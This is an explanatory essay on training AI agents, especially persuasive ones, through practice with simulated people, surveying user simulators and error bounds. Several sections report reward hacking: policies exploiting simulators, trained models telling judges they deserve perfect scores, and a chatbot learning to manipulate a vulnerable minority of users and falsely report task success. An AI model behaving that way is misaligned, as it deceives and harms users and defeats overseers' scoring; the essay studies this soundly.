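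For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a simulator on more than 10 million records of interaction with real software. The team then had the simulator act as a search engine for 1,000 invented worlds, one of which included a ranking of 2029's smartphones. An agent that practised only in these worlds improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on a test of real web research, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6.

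The simulated practice did better partly because the team had told the simulator never to give a full answer in the search results. The agent had to open pages to find what it needed, and it went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4. The agent that practiced with the live search engine often found enough in the results, and came to open only 1.5. So some of what the agent learned in simulation came from the researchers, who knew which habit their agents lacked. It could learn the habit even though every fact in its practice worlds was made up. The simulator didn't have to be very accurate about the real web either, and it scored below 38 out of 100 when the team tested how well it predicted real search results.

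Simulated practice didn't always help. On a test of everyday computer tasks, practice with a weaker simulator left the agent's score at about 48, while practice with the better one raised it to 55. On a test covering many applications, practice lowered the score slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5, when the simulator had no detailed instructions about the software's hidden state. With such instructions, the score rose to 36.1. People have far more hidden state than software does, and nobody can write most of it down for the simulator.

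### Can a closed loop gain anything?

During Dreamer 4's imagined practice, no new information arrives from the game. It is natural to ask where the improvement comes from, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule it out. Let W be some fact about the world, X data that depend on W, and Y anything computed from X, with or without random numbers. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For social skill, the chain runs from people to records, from records to a simulator, and from the simulator to a policy:

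I(policy; people) ≤ I(simulator; people) ≤ I(records; people).

Suppose the donors in some town either enjoy flattery or resent it, and the records come from fundraisers who never flattered anyone. If nothing else in the records bears on the question, they contain no information about which is true. A policy trained on a billion conversations simulated from those records contains none either, however confidently it has learned to flatter.

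Recent papers apply the theorem to models that train on their own output. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses it to show that such a training loop can't gain information about the world without an outside signal, such as new data or a check against the truth. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) adds that in practice the loop usually loses information, because samples are finite and training is imperfect. It describes a case in which a model's critiques looked plausible in every round while quality collapsed over the run. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem called model collapse, in which successive models trained on each other's output lose the diversity of the original data. If this happened to a simulator of people, it would probably first lose the ability to simulate unusual people.

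Practice can still improve a policy, because the theorem limits information, not scores. Recording which of the 8,000 scripts is best takes only 13 bits, far less information than the donor simulator contains, but those 13 bits raise the policy's chance of getting a gift from 20% to 60%.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, shows how large the effect can be. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, the program started with only the rules of Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a human champion. DeepMind (2017) explains that each round of training made the program slightly stronger, which made the games it learned from slightly better.

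AlphaZero used computation to make usable what the rules of its games already determined. How much this helps depends on the computation. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on rows of 64 cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, asking them to predict each row 48 steps ahead. With one rule, the models learned the pattern almost immediately and had nothing left to learn. With another, the results looked random and the models made no progress. With a third, the models kept improving as they got more computing power. Simulated conversations could be like any of these, and Finzi and colleagues warn that even rich structure may be useless for a particular task.

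In a further experiment, their models could predict a row's end state from its start but were worse at inferring the start from the end. The same is probably true of persuasion, so it would be easier to learn to predict how donors will respond to an appeal than to work out which appeal would produce a given response.

AlphaGo Zero doesn't contradict the results about closed loops, because the fixed rules of Go decided who won each game, whatever the network predicted. If the network had also decided who won, its mistakes could have reinforced themselves. When a policy practises on simulated people, a fixed simulator can play the same role as the rules, since its donors don't become more generous just because the policy expects them to. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improvement, but accepts that a system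 can improve if it tests proposed changes by some criterion other than reproducing its own outputs. The number of simulated gifts is such a criterion, though it is less accurate than the rules of Go because a simulator only approximates how people behave.

A language model can sometimes judge its own answers, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. When a model can pick the better of its own answers, training on those answers can raise the average quality of what it produces. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports such a gap on three sets of test questions when the model chose its most common answer.

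Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If it answers 101 times independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors but makes systematic ones worse. If a model wrongly answers 60% of the time that donors like flattery, the majority will give that answer about 98% of the time.

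### What imagined practice can add

Imagined practice can make a policy more consistent. It raised the share of games in which Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe from 17% to 29%. Practice could similarly help a negotiator who knows not to accept the first offer but sometimes does. It can also combine skills that the records show only separately, such as calming an angry customer and closing a sale, and it can be used to search for approaches that nobody has used, like the 60% script.

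Practice inside a model can't supply a missing fact about people or institutions. If a ministry has an unwritten rule that every application must first go to a certain deputy, and the records contain no hint of it, a policy trained on a simulated ministry will probably send its applications to the wrong official.

Only real observations can fill such gaps, but imagined practice can greatly reduce how many are needed. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the script that did best in simulation succeeds 60% of the time with real people, or only 20%, like an ordinary script. Twenty real conversations are enough, because if the developer trusts the script when at least eight of them end in a gift, the chance of a mistake is about 3%. Without simulation, trying all 8,000 scripts on 20 real people each would take 160,000 conversations.

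Developers of AI agents that do machine-learning research already combine simulation with real tests in this way. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), a language model predicts how each experiment would turn out, and real runs help correct the scale of its predictions throughout training. The system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) actually runs a few of the proposals its simulator rates highest, then adds the results to the records the simulator uses to make predictions. These runs test the simulator where a policy is most likely to be exploiting its errors. They are less likely to reveal good approaches that the simulator wrongly rates as poor, because the system rarely tries them.

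## Can pretrained language models serve as the simulator?

Dreamer 4 learned its simulator from recordings of people playing Minecraft. A system that practises persuasion needs a simulator of people, and the main reply to the circularity objection is that AI companies have already built one as a by-product of pretraining language models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. People wrote most of that text, and what they wrote depended on what they believed, wanted and felt. A model that represents these things predicts the text better, so pretraining favours models that represent the writers as well as their words. On this view, a simulator of people exists before anyone has trained a system to influence them, and the system can practise in it without trials on real people.

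### What it takes to predict text

The pseudonymous writer janus, in *Simulators* (2022), compares a pretrained model to a law of physics, which applies equally to a person and a rock. A language model likewise continues whatever text it receives, one token at a time, and characters with plans and opinions can appear in the text and disappear again. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and argues that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power. One model could therefore play a generous donor, a suspicious one or one who is bad at arithmetic, depending on the prompt. It could also play people absent from its training text, as long as they resemble people who might have appeared there.

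Yudkowsky (2023) adds in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. For example, anyone with a password can compute its hash, a scrambled version that is practically impossible to reverse, and write down the hash followed by the password. Predicting the password from the hash would require reversing it. Similarly, predicting someone's next slip of the tongue takes detailed knowledge of that person, though making the slip takes no skill. A good enough predictor could act out a donor's mistakes without being prone to them.

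Two AI researchers who replied to Yudkowsky doubted how much we can infer from this about actual models. Paul Christiano imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by guessing. Jan Kulveit pointed out that training will use a model's limited capacity where it reduces error most. So the difficulty of perfect prediction shows what pretraining rewards, but not how much any particular model has learned.

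Yudkowsky and Kulveit also disagree about how a model would make its predictions, which matters for the coverage version of the objection. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do. Kulveit thinks the simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them. If a simulator roughly reproduces the process behind people's reactions, its simulated donors should react realistically even to an appeal nobody has tried. A simulator that makes its predictions some other way could match every recorded reaction and still be wrong about a new appeal.

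### Sutton's objection

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that language models have any model of the world. He argues that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, an ordinary conversation provides no information about what the right thing to say would have been, so a language model has no truth to check itself against. He also claims that it makes no real prediction about the other person's reply, because an unexpected reply doesn't change the model.

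Patel answered that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next, and that predicting a token and adjusting to the error is a way of learning from surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

That description fits a chatbot's own lines, but a model trained on transcripts also predicts the donor's lines. For those lines, the next token is part of the donor's response, and training checks the prediction against what the donor actually said. Sutton's main distinction also matters less for conversation than for rockets, because much of what happens in a conversation is what people say.

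The distinction matters more when the goal is an action. A donor may promise a gift and never send it. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, note that text records what people say about their actions, not the actions themselves. A simulated person who is asked what they will do is likely to state an intention, and real people often fail to carry out their intentions. Kang and colleagues suggest moving the simulation forward in time and asking what the person has just done, since people usually describe past actions accurately. They offer this as advice, not a tested result.

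Sutton is also right that once a model's training is finished, it doesn't learn permanently from a surprising reply. A policy can still practise with that model as its simulator, but a simulator of last year's donors may be wrong about this year's donors.

### Does the reply concede the objection?

An objector could accept everything so far and argue that it confirms the objection. The simulator works only because the model first learned to understand people from records of real people, not from simulation, as the objection said it would have to.

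The reply concedes this, but it also removes the reason to expect slow progress, because the text already exists, like the recordings that Dreamer 4 learned from. In the data version, *n* can be close to zero however much old text the model has read. The builders didn't need to be good with people either, because whatever understanding the model has came from reducing its prediction error. The objection can therefore be right about where social understanding comes from and still be wrong to predict slow progress, because acquiring that understanding no longer limits how fast progress can be.

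All this assumes that the simulated people are good enough to learn from, and that depends on which model plays them and how its developers trained it.

### Why chatbots make poor stand-ins

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. The easiest way to get one is to ask a chatbot to play the part. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes five ways chatbots playing this role differ from people.

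Chatbots have too much knowledge to simulate a beginner well. When Lin and Tomlin asked one to play a beginner in linear algebra, it followed every explanation immediately, corrected the teacher and then proved a graduate-level theorem. Chatbots also retain everything in the conversation, whereas people lose track, which is why a good explainer repeats things and breaks them into pieces.

Pretrained language models also comply too readily. A real patient may hide a symptom, or may not recall it until the doctor asks in the right way, but a simulated patient volunteers every symptom. A developer can add an instruction such as "don't mention this unless asked", but Lin and Tomlin doubt that anyone can write enough of these rules by hand.

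The last two faults concern beliefs and desires, and they matter most for persuasion. A chatbot's beliefs are unstable. Many models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 even though they could correctly explain how to compare decimals. People are inconsistent too, but in more predictable ways, such as refusing to believe something that threatens their identity. A chatbot also doesn't really want anything. If told to buy a good first espresso machine, it accepts the first reasonable suggestion because it will never have to use the machine. Telling it to be persistent makes it stubborn but doesn't give it a reason to be.

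Much of this comes from the training that follows pretraining. A base model, which has had only pretraining, produces text in many voices. Developers then train it to follow instructions and be helpful in one consistent voice. Kang and colleagues describe the difference with a formula for the probability of an utterance *u* in a context *c*:

p(*u* | *c*) = ∫ p(*u* | *c*, *z*) p(*z* | *c*) d*z*

Here *z* stands for everything about the speaker that the text doesn't state, such as mood, beliefs and goals. A base model in effect averages over all possible speakers, and including someone's earlier dialogue narrows the range. After assistant training, the personality part of *z* hardly depends on the context, so the model produces nearly the same character everywhere.

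In one of their comparisons, the simulated user was planning a trip and had a private list of ten preferences. Asked at the start how they were doing, a real person and a base model both replied with a short pleasantry, while a chatbot said it wanted places with outdoor seating and COVID precautions. Across model families, chatbots stated 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of the gap is an artefact, since chatbots copy the wording of their instructions, which makes their preferences easier to count.

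In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. The same customer-service agent, based on GPT-5.5, completed the task with 63.6% of real people and with 82.4% to 84.4% of customers played by three frontier models, depending on the model. A developer who tested the agent only on these simulated customers would overestimate its success rate with real people by about 20 percentage points.

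Base models don't solve the problem by themselves. Kang and colleagues found that base models' utterances closely resembled human ones as a group, scoring 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity measure where 1 means indistinguishable. But when Phan and colleagues had two small base models play the customer, the agent's success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people. This is probably because, as Kang and colleagues note, base models sometimes wander off the subject and can lose track of what the speaker wanted. Their remedy is a "tandem", in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a chatbot picks one but can't edit it. The tandem kept nearly all of the base model's variety and came closer to the order in which people make requests and give information.

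### Training a model to play people

Other researchers train models specifically for the role, and the results depend heavily on what the training rewards. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compares two rewards for training a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of a conversation, using about 11,000 everyday conversations. One reward was a second language model's score for how well the predicted line matched the meaning and information of the real one. The other was the log-probability that the model being trained assigned to the real line.

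They tried each version with and without letting the model reason in writing first. For the log-probability version, reasoning creates a difficulty, because the probability of the real line *y* after a conversation *x* is an average over every possible chain of reasoning *z*. Gandhi and colleagues got round this by maximising a lower bound:

log p(*y* | *x*) ≥ E[log p(*y* | *x*, *z*)]

where E is the average over reasoning that the model itself produces. In practice the model tries several chains of reasoning, and training reinforces the ones that made the real line more likely.

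The win rate in the table is how often human annotators preferred the model's line to the real one. A rate of 50% would mean they liked both equally.

| Training | Mean log-probability of the real line | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real lines, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
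| Real lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

On a per-token reading, the best method raised the typical probability of each token in the real line from about 3% to 29%. The judge's scores also rose throughout training, because the models had learned to write long, accommodating replies full of affirmations, which the judge rated highly though people did not. Reasoning also made the models better at producing such replies. The study used conversations that people had written to illustrate daily life. It was also small, with two annotators and 100 test items, but a win rate of zero is hard to attribute to chance.

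In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the judge but had it explain its scores. Their model, Ditto, drafts a reply, receives a written critique and uses it to try again. Ditto is trained on both attempts so that it eventually writes better replies without a critique. Its average score on ten tests rose from 0.533 to 0.726, compared with 0.678 for training on scores alone and 0.663 for GPT-5.4. The gains are convincing on tests with right answers, such as questions about what a character in a story believes. Other tests are scored by a judge, usually the same small model that wrote the critiques, and those scores deserve less trust given Gandhi and colleagues' result.

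One of Sun and colleagues' examples also shows that a model can score higher without simulating a person more realistically. The model played a seller who wanted $17.30 from a buyer with less cash. Between the first training step and the hundredth, its score for reaching its goal rose from 1 to 3 and its score for learning about the buyer rose from 2 to 6, but its score for believability stayed at 7.

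The largest open project trains on real human lines first and uses judges later. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including chat logs, forum threads and psychology experiments. Where a source lacked a description of the speaker, a language model wrote one from the first 60% of the conversation, so that the description couldn't give away the ending. Training a base model on this collection made it much better at predicting human turns. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of 23 tests, and trained one 8-billion-parameter model, Osim, on the experts' best answers.

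The experts also gamed the judges. In 20% to 25% of cases on one test of social interaction, characters said things aimed at the judge, such as that their relationship deserved a perfect score. On tests where the judge deducted points for errors, the model learned to say almost nothing, with replies such as "I'm fine". Adding a detector largely stopped the first trick, and changing the scoring method largely stopped the second. Osim averaged 64.6 on the 23 tests, about level with GPT-5.5 at 65.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 65.5, and did best on conversation.

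Nearly all of this training data came from existing records, which supports the reply to the data version of the objection. Phan and colleagues' simulator, also called Mimesis, needed additional data because ordinary logs record what people typed but not why. Phan and colleagues therefore asked users to report their reasons for each message and their reactions to each answer. From these reports they identified 13 habits of real users, such as judging by criteria they never mention, changing their requirements partway through and refusing to clarify, and trained the simulator to show these habits at suitable moments.

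### Characters who know too much

A language model that writes both sides of a conversation has access to both characters' secrets, and this once made simulated social life look much more successful than it was. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both long since superseded, on scenarios in which two characters had private goals. In one condition, a single model wrote the whole scene. In another, two copies of a model played one character each and saw only that character's information. In a third, the two copies could also read each other's goals and secrets.

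The characters achieved their goals significantly more often when one model wrote both of them than when two copies each played one. When the task was to find a friend in common, letting the two copies read each other's information closed the gap, so the missing information had caused it. Sharing information didn't close the gap when the characters haggled over a second-hand item. The single model always brought the buyer and seller to a deal, while separately played characters tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. Human raters also found the single model's scenes more natural. Yet training GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of these scenes helped it only a little when it had to play one character without access to the other's information. A policy trained by practising in such scenes would get no practice with buyers who walk away.

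Later models are much better at keeping track of who knows what. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 93 out of 100 on FanToM, a set of questions about conversations that some participants partly missed. Osim scored 49.2 on the hardest scenarios from the collection used in 2024, compared with 32.4 for the best frontier model. Most of Osim's improvement over its base model came from learning to predict human behaviour, which raised the score from 21.4 to 45.6 before any reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that a model picks up social skill by predicting skilled people, although Osim's training data included conversations from the same collection.

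Kang and colleagues report that both base models and chatbots have difficulty "unknowing" things their character wouldn't know. The models make many typical human errors, but usually less often than people do. A simulated investor would probably recognize a fraud more often than a real one does.

### How close the trained simulators come

Phan and colleagues tried several purpose-built simulators on the customer-service test where frontier models were about 20 points too easy, and all of them came within 10.3 points of real people. In a related test, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how closely simulated customers' reactions to the agent agreed with those of real customers. Osim scored 93.2, compared with 93.5 for real people, although it had not been trained on customer-service conversations of this kind.

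Human judges can no longer always tell simulated users from real ones. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw one conversation with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the model had been trained to simulate users.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it seems. Kang and colleagues point out that a simulator could fool people by always giving the most typical human reply, while real people would give many different ones. A fundraiser who practised on it would never meet an unusual donor. Other measurements still show a gap between simulated and real users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, the best simulator in its comparison, and reports that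 real conversations still led by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on covering what the user was supposed to ask for. Zhou, Sun and colleagues add that their data over-represent English-language and Western sources, and that matching average behaviour doesn't mean matching any particular group.

These results also count against the skill version of the objection. If simulating people required the same skill as dealing with them, the most capable assistants should make the best simulated people. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the weakest at behaving like real customers. Osim did far better, even though it was worse than frontier models at working out what characters believe, scoring 83 on one such test against GPT-5.5's 99. The assistants may well know how to play a difficult customer but fail to do so because they were trained to be helpful. If so, they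 don't lack understanding, and a modest amount of further training can fix much of the problem.

A small specialised model is also far cheaper to run. According to the UserLM-2.0 paper, 100 usable conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The search through 8,000 fundraising scripts involves 3.2 million conversations, so at those prices simulating the donors would cost about $3,500 with UserLM-2.0 and $6.6 million with GPT-5.6 Sol.

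## How accurate must the simulator be?

Even the best user simulators differ from real people, but premise 3 of the objection requires only a simulator faithful enough to teach the skill. How much error that allows depends partly on how errors in predicting single replies add up over a conversation. Reinforcement learning has a standard result about this, the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr proved the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

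### How errors add up

Suppose a fundraiser's policy talks to a real donor and to a simulated one, for *H* turns each. At one turn, the real donor has a 30% chance of saying yes and a 70% chance of saying no, while the simulator predicts 32% and 68%. The two distributions share 30 points of "yes" and 68 points of "no", for an overlap of 98%, so the simulator is wrong with probability 2%. Let *e* be the largest such error at any turn.

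As long as the two conversations have been identical so far, we can pair up the chances so that both donors give the same reply with probability at least 1 − *e*. The conversations then stay identical to the end with probability at least (1 − *e*)ᴴ. Identical conversations have the same outcome, so the real and simulated success rates can differ only because of conversations that diverge somewhere:

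|J(π, P) − J(π, P̂)| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ

The table gives the largest possible gap between the two success rates, in percentage points.

| Error per turn | 3 turns | 10 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 18 | 64 |
| 5% | 14 | 40 | 92 |
| 20% | 49 | 89 | 100 |

Older proofs in effect add up the errors, which for ten turns at 20% gives a meaningless 200 points.

The gap is this large only if every error is in the same direction and nothing later undoes it. For example, the real donor might never give, while the simulated donor has a 2% chance at each turn of making a binding pledge. After ten turns, the policy has succeeded 18% of the time in simulation and never in reality. Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of environments to prove that their bound can't be lowered. In most conversations the errors would partly cancel, because a simulated donor who is slightly too warm at one point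 may be slightly too cold at another.

Lobel and Parr show that the policy that does best in simulation can fall short of the best available policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one. With an error of 2% per turn over ten turns, the chosen policy could be up to 37 points worse than the best. A simulator with that error rate therefore guarantees fairly little, although it may work well in practice.

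### Why training finds the errors

The lemma applies only if *e* holds in every situation the policy reaches. Developers usually measure the simulator's average error on recorded conversations instead, in which other people chose what to say. Dann, Mansour and Mohri point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at a single crucial step, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly.

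Suppose a donor simulator is wrong in 1% of ordinary turns, which make up 95% of the records, and in 20% of unusual turns, which make up the rest. Its average error is just under 2%, so a developer might expect a gap of at most 18 points over ten turns. Suppose also that the errors in unusual turns favour the fundraiser, perhaps because the simulated donors become too generous whenever their childhood is mentioned.

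A policy that sometimes brings up the donor's childhood will score better when it does, so training will make it do so more often. If it ends up spending every turn on that subject, the error is 20% per turn and the gap can be as large as 89 points. The simulator has not changed, but the policy now uses it only where it is least accurate.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that separates these causes. One term is the simulator's error on the recorded data, and the other is the distance between the new policy and the policy that produced the data. Collecting more records of the same kind reduces the first term, while practice usually increases the second. This is the coverage version of the objection in mathematical form. But the second term only limits how large the error could be, and the error of a simulator that generalises well may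 be far below that limit.

### Picking the best of 8,000 scripts

Even errors that favour no particular kind of script can mislead a developer who compares enough scripts. Suppose all 8,000 fundraising scripts really succeed 20% of the time, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the largest will be about 3.8 standard deviations, or 19 points, so the top-scoring script will appear to succeed about 39% of the time. Running more simulated conversations per script won't help, because it reduces only the sampling noise and not the simulator's own errors.

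Whether this matters depends on how good the best script really is. Suppose one script succeeds 60% of the time. A simulator with 5-point errors will almost certainly rank it first, because the best of the ordinary scripts would appear to succeed only about 39% of the time. With 10-point errors, the best ordinary script would appear to succeed about 58% of the time, and the 60% script would rank first only slightly more than half the time.

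Longer searches inflate the winner's apparent success rate slowly. Suppose all 10 trillion possible scripts of ten messages really succeeded 20% of the time, and the simulator's errors were 5 points. The winner would then appear to succeed about 57% of the time. In practice, similar scripts would share many of their errors, so the inflation would probably be smaller.

Selection error of this kind wastes a developer's time but does little other harm, because the winning script works as well as any other. Simulator exploitation can do more harm, since a policy shaped by the simulator's errors may do worse with real people than an untrained one.

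### Errors that don't matter

Many simulator errors don't change which policy scores best. If a simulator overestimates every script's success rate by 10 points, the best script still ranks first. Simulated donors can also mention the weather more often than real donors do, as long as this doesn't change whether they give. A policy could still learn well from such a simulator, even though *e* might be very large if measured by exact wording.

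Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. A value function *v* assigns each situation a number for how promising it is. To evaluate a policy π, an algorithm repeatedly computes

T_π *v*(*s*) = E[*r* + γ*v*(*s′*)]

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both for every policy and function in the set. If the value functions depend only on how willing the donor is to give, a model that correctly predicts changes in willingness is as useful as a perfect one, whatever its donors talk about.

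Grimm and colleagues tested the principle on small tasks, such as moving through a grid of four rooms and balancing a pole. They trained some models to predict the next state and others to get these value calculations right. Policies learned from the second kind generally did better, especially when the models were too small to represent everything. They interpret MuZero, which doesn't have to reproduce the board, as a large-scale use of the principle.

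The principle weakens premise 3 for narrow skills. A simulator used only to practise asking for a gift can leave out most of what a person is. But Grimm and colleagues also prove that the set of adequate models shrinks as the number of policies and value functions grows, until only the perfect model remains. A simulator meant to teach fundraising, building long-term trust and office politics could leave out much less.

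An objector might answer that knowing what a simulator can leave out already takes social understanding. But MuZero's developers didn't have to know which features of a Go position matter, because the model learned what to keep by training on the results of games. A simulator of donors could learn the same way if the records show who gave. This would be harder for trust, which records seldom measure.

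Dann and colleagues warn that a simulator can be right about the best policy's success rate and still be arbitrarily wrong about every other policy's. If it overrates a bad policy enough, a learner who relies on it will choose that policy over the best one.

### Do realistic people make better practice partners?

Even where realism is possible, it may not be what a learner needs. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a self-driving car in traffic simulated by eight different models of human drivers, then tested each policy against versions of all eight models fitted to separate recordings of German motorways.

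One of the models was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead. A policy trained and tested with these drivers scored an average of 26.9, but policies trained with five of the other models did better in the same test. In three of those five models, between 45% and 63% of the simulated drivers crashed, compared with 0.06% for the Intelligent Driver Model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult partners helps a policy cope with more situations. Difficulty alone wasn't enough, since drivers that accelerated and steered at random crashed more than 90% of the time and produced poor policies.

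The same paper studied a robot hand learning to take objects from people. It compared six simulated training partners using the Fréchet distance, a common measure of how closely simulated movements resemble human ones. The partner that scored best was the worst to train with under every setting tried. Other measures did well in one task or setting and badly in another, and none was reliable throughout. All the tests used models fitted to human data rather than live people, so the findings show only which policies cope with a range of simulated humans.

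Better simulators seem to help in conversation. Phan and colleagues trained agents in eight environments with Mimesis, their purpose-built user simulator, and compared them with agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. The Mimesis-trained agents did better with all nine simulated users that neither group had practised on. Mimesis is a more realistic user than GPT-5.5 but also a less cooperative one, so the advantage may come from realism, difficulty or both.

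### Policies that exploited their simulators

In the best-known case of simulator exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *World Models*) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a room from the video game Doom. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a simulator on them, and then trained the agent entirely inside that simulator, which they called its dream. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

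The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, so exploiting a simulator doesn't take a sophisticated learner. But it had the unusual advantage of reading the simulator's internal state as well as what a player would see.

Ha and Schmidhuber could change how random the simulator was by adjusting a setting called temperature.

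| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so at the two lowest temperatures the agent did slightly worse than random despite a nearly perfect score in the dream. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn from. More randomness made practice harder but, up to a point, led to much better scores in the real game.

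*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar effect with language models. It trained an agent to complete tasks for simulated users, all played by one language model at either a low or a high temperature. The agent got higher rewards, and got them faster, with the low-temperature users. But its performance with users played by a different model rose at first and then fell as training continued. The agent had apparently learned to phrase questions in ways that suited the first model in particular. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) also warns that simulated users often agree with an agent's mistakes, so the agent can learn to win approval without completing the task.

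#### Errors in the score

A simulator can predict every reply correctly and still teach the wrong thing if the conversations are scored wrongly. Many social goals have no obvious outcome to count, so developers often ask a language model to judge how well a conversation went.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 both to produce training conversations and to score them. It trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on role-played negotiations and other social scenes, keeping the conversations in which GPT-4 rated a character as coming closest to achieving its goal. The model learned first from GPT-4's conversations and then from its own highest-rated ones. On a set of difficult scenes, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 out of 10 for achieving its goals, nearly the same as the 5.89 it gave a GPT-4 agent, but human raters gave the trained model 4.29 and the GPT-4 agent 5.25.

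The trained model was 0.18 points behind according to the judge and 0.96 points behind according to people. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also grew during training. Human raters still thought the model had improved at achieving its goals, and they rated it about 2 points more believable than the original Mistral-7B. Practice had taught it some social skill and some ability to get high scores from GPT-4, and the judge's score couldn't separate the two. The other character in these test scenes was also a language model, so the human ratings measure how the conversations looked to observers.

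#### Manipulating a vulnerable few

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot to get positive ratings from simulated users. They chose situations in which a user might reward bad behaviour, such as encouraging the user to do something harmful or falsely reporting that a task had succeeded. The chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these situations before training, but learned to manipulate and deceive users within a few rounds.

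In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their character and to manipulate them, while giving the others appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot scored the same as before training.

This was simulator exploitation only if the vulnerability doesn't exist in real users. Williams and colleagues wrote it into the simulator's instructions. They argue that a small minority of real people plausibly react this way, but they didn't test the chatbot on real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. If they are right, the chatbot learned something that could work on people.

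The experiment shows that a policy can learn to choose its targets and adapt to them without talking to real people. But the researchers supplied the knowledge of what worked on whom, so the result isn't evidence that a simulator can reveal human weaknesses its builders don't know about. The result is also limited to very short interactions. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour.

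### What the remedies cost

A developer can train several simulators and average their predictions (an ensemble). With four simulators whose errors are independent, the typical error falls from 5 points to 2.5, and the best of 8,000 ordinary scripts appears to succeed about 30% of the time instead of 39%. The search also needs four times as many simulated conversations, which raises the cost from about $3,500 to $14,000 at UserLM-2.0's prices.

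That drawback is small, but it is hard to find simulators whose errors are independent. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many mistakes about people, and averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake. If half the variance of the errors is common to all four simulators, the winner still appears to succeed about 35% of the time.

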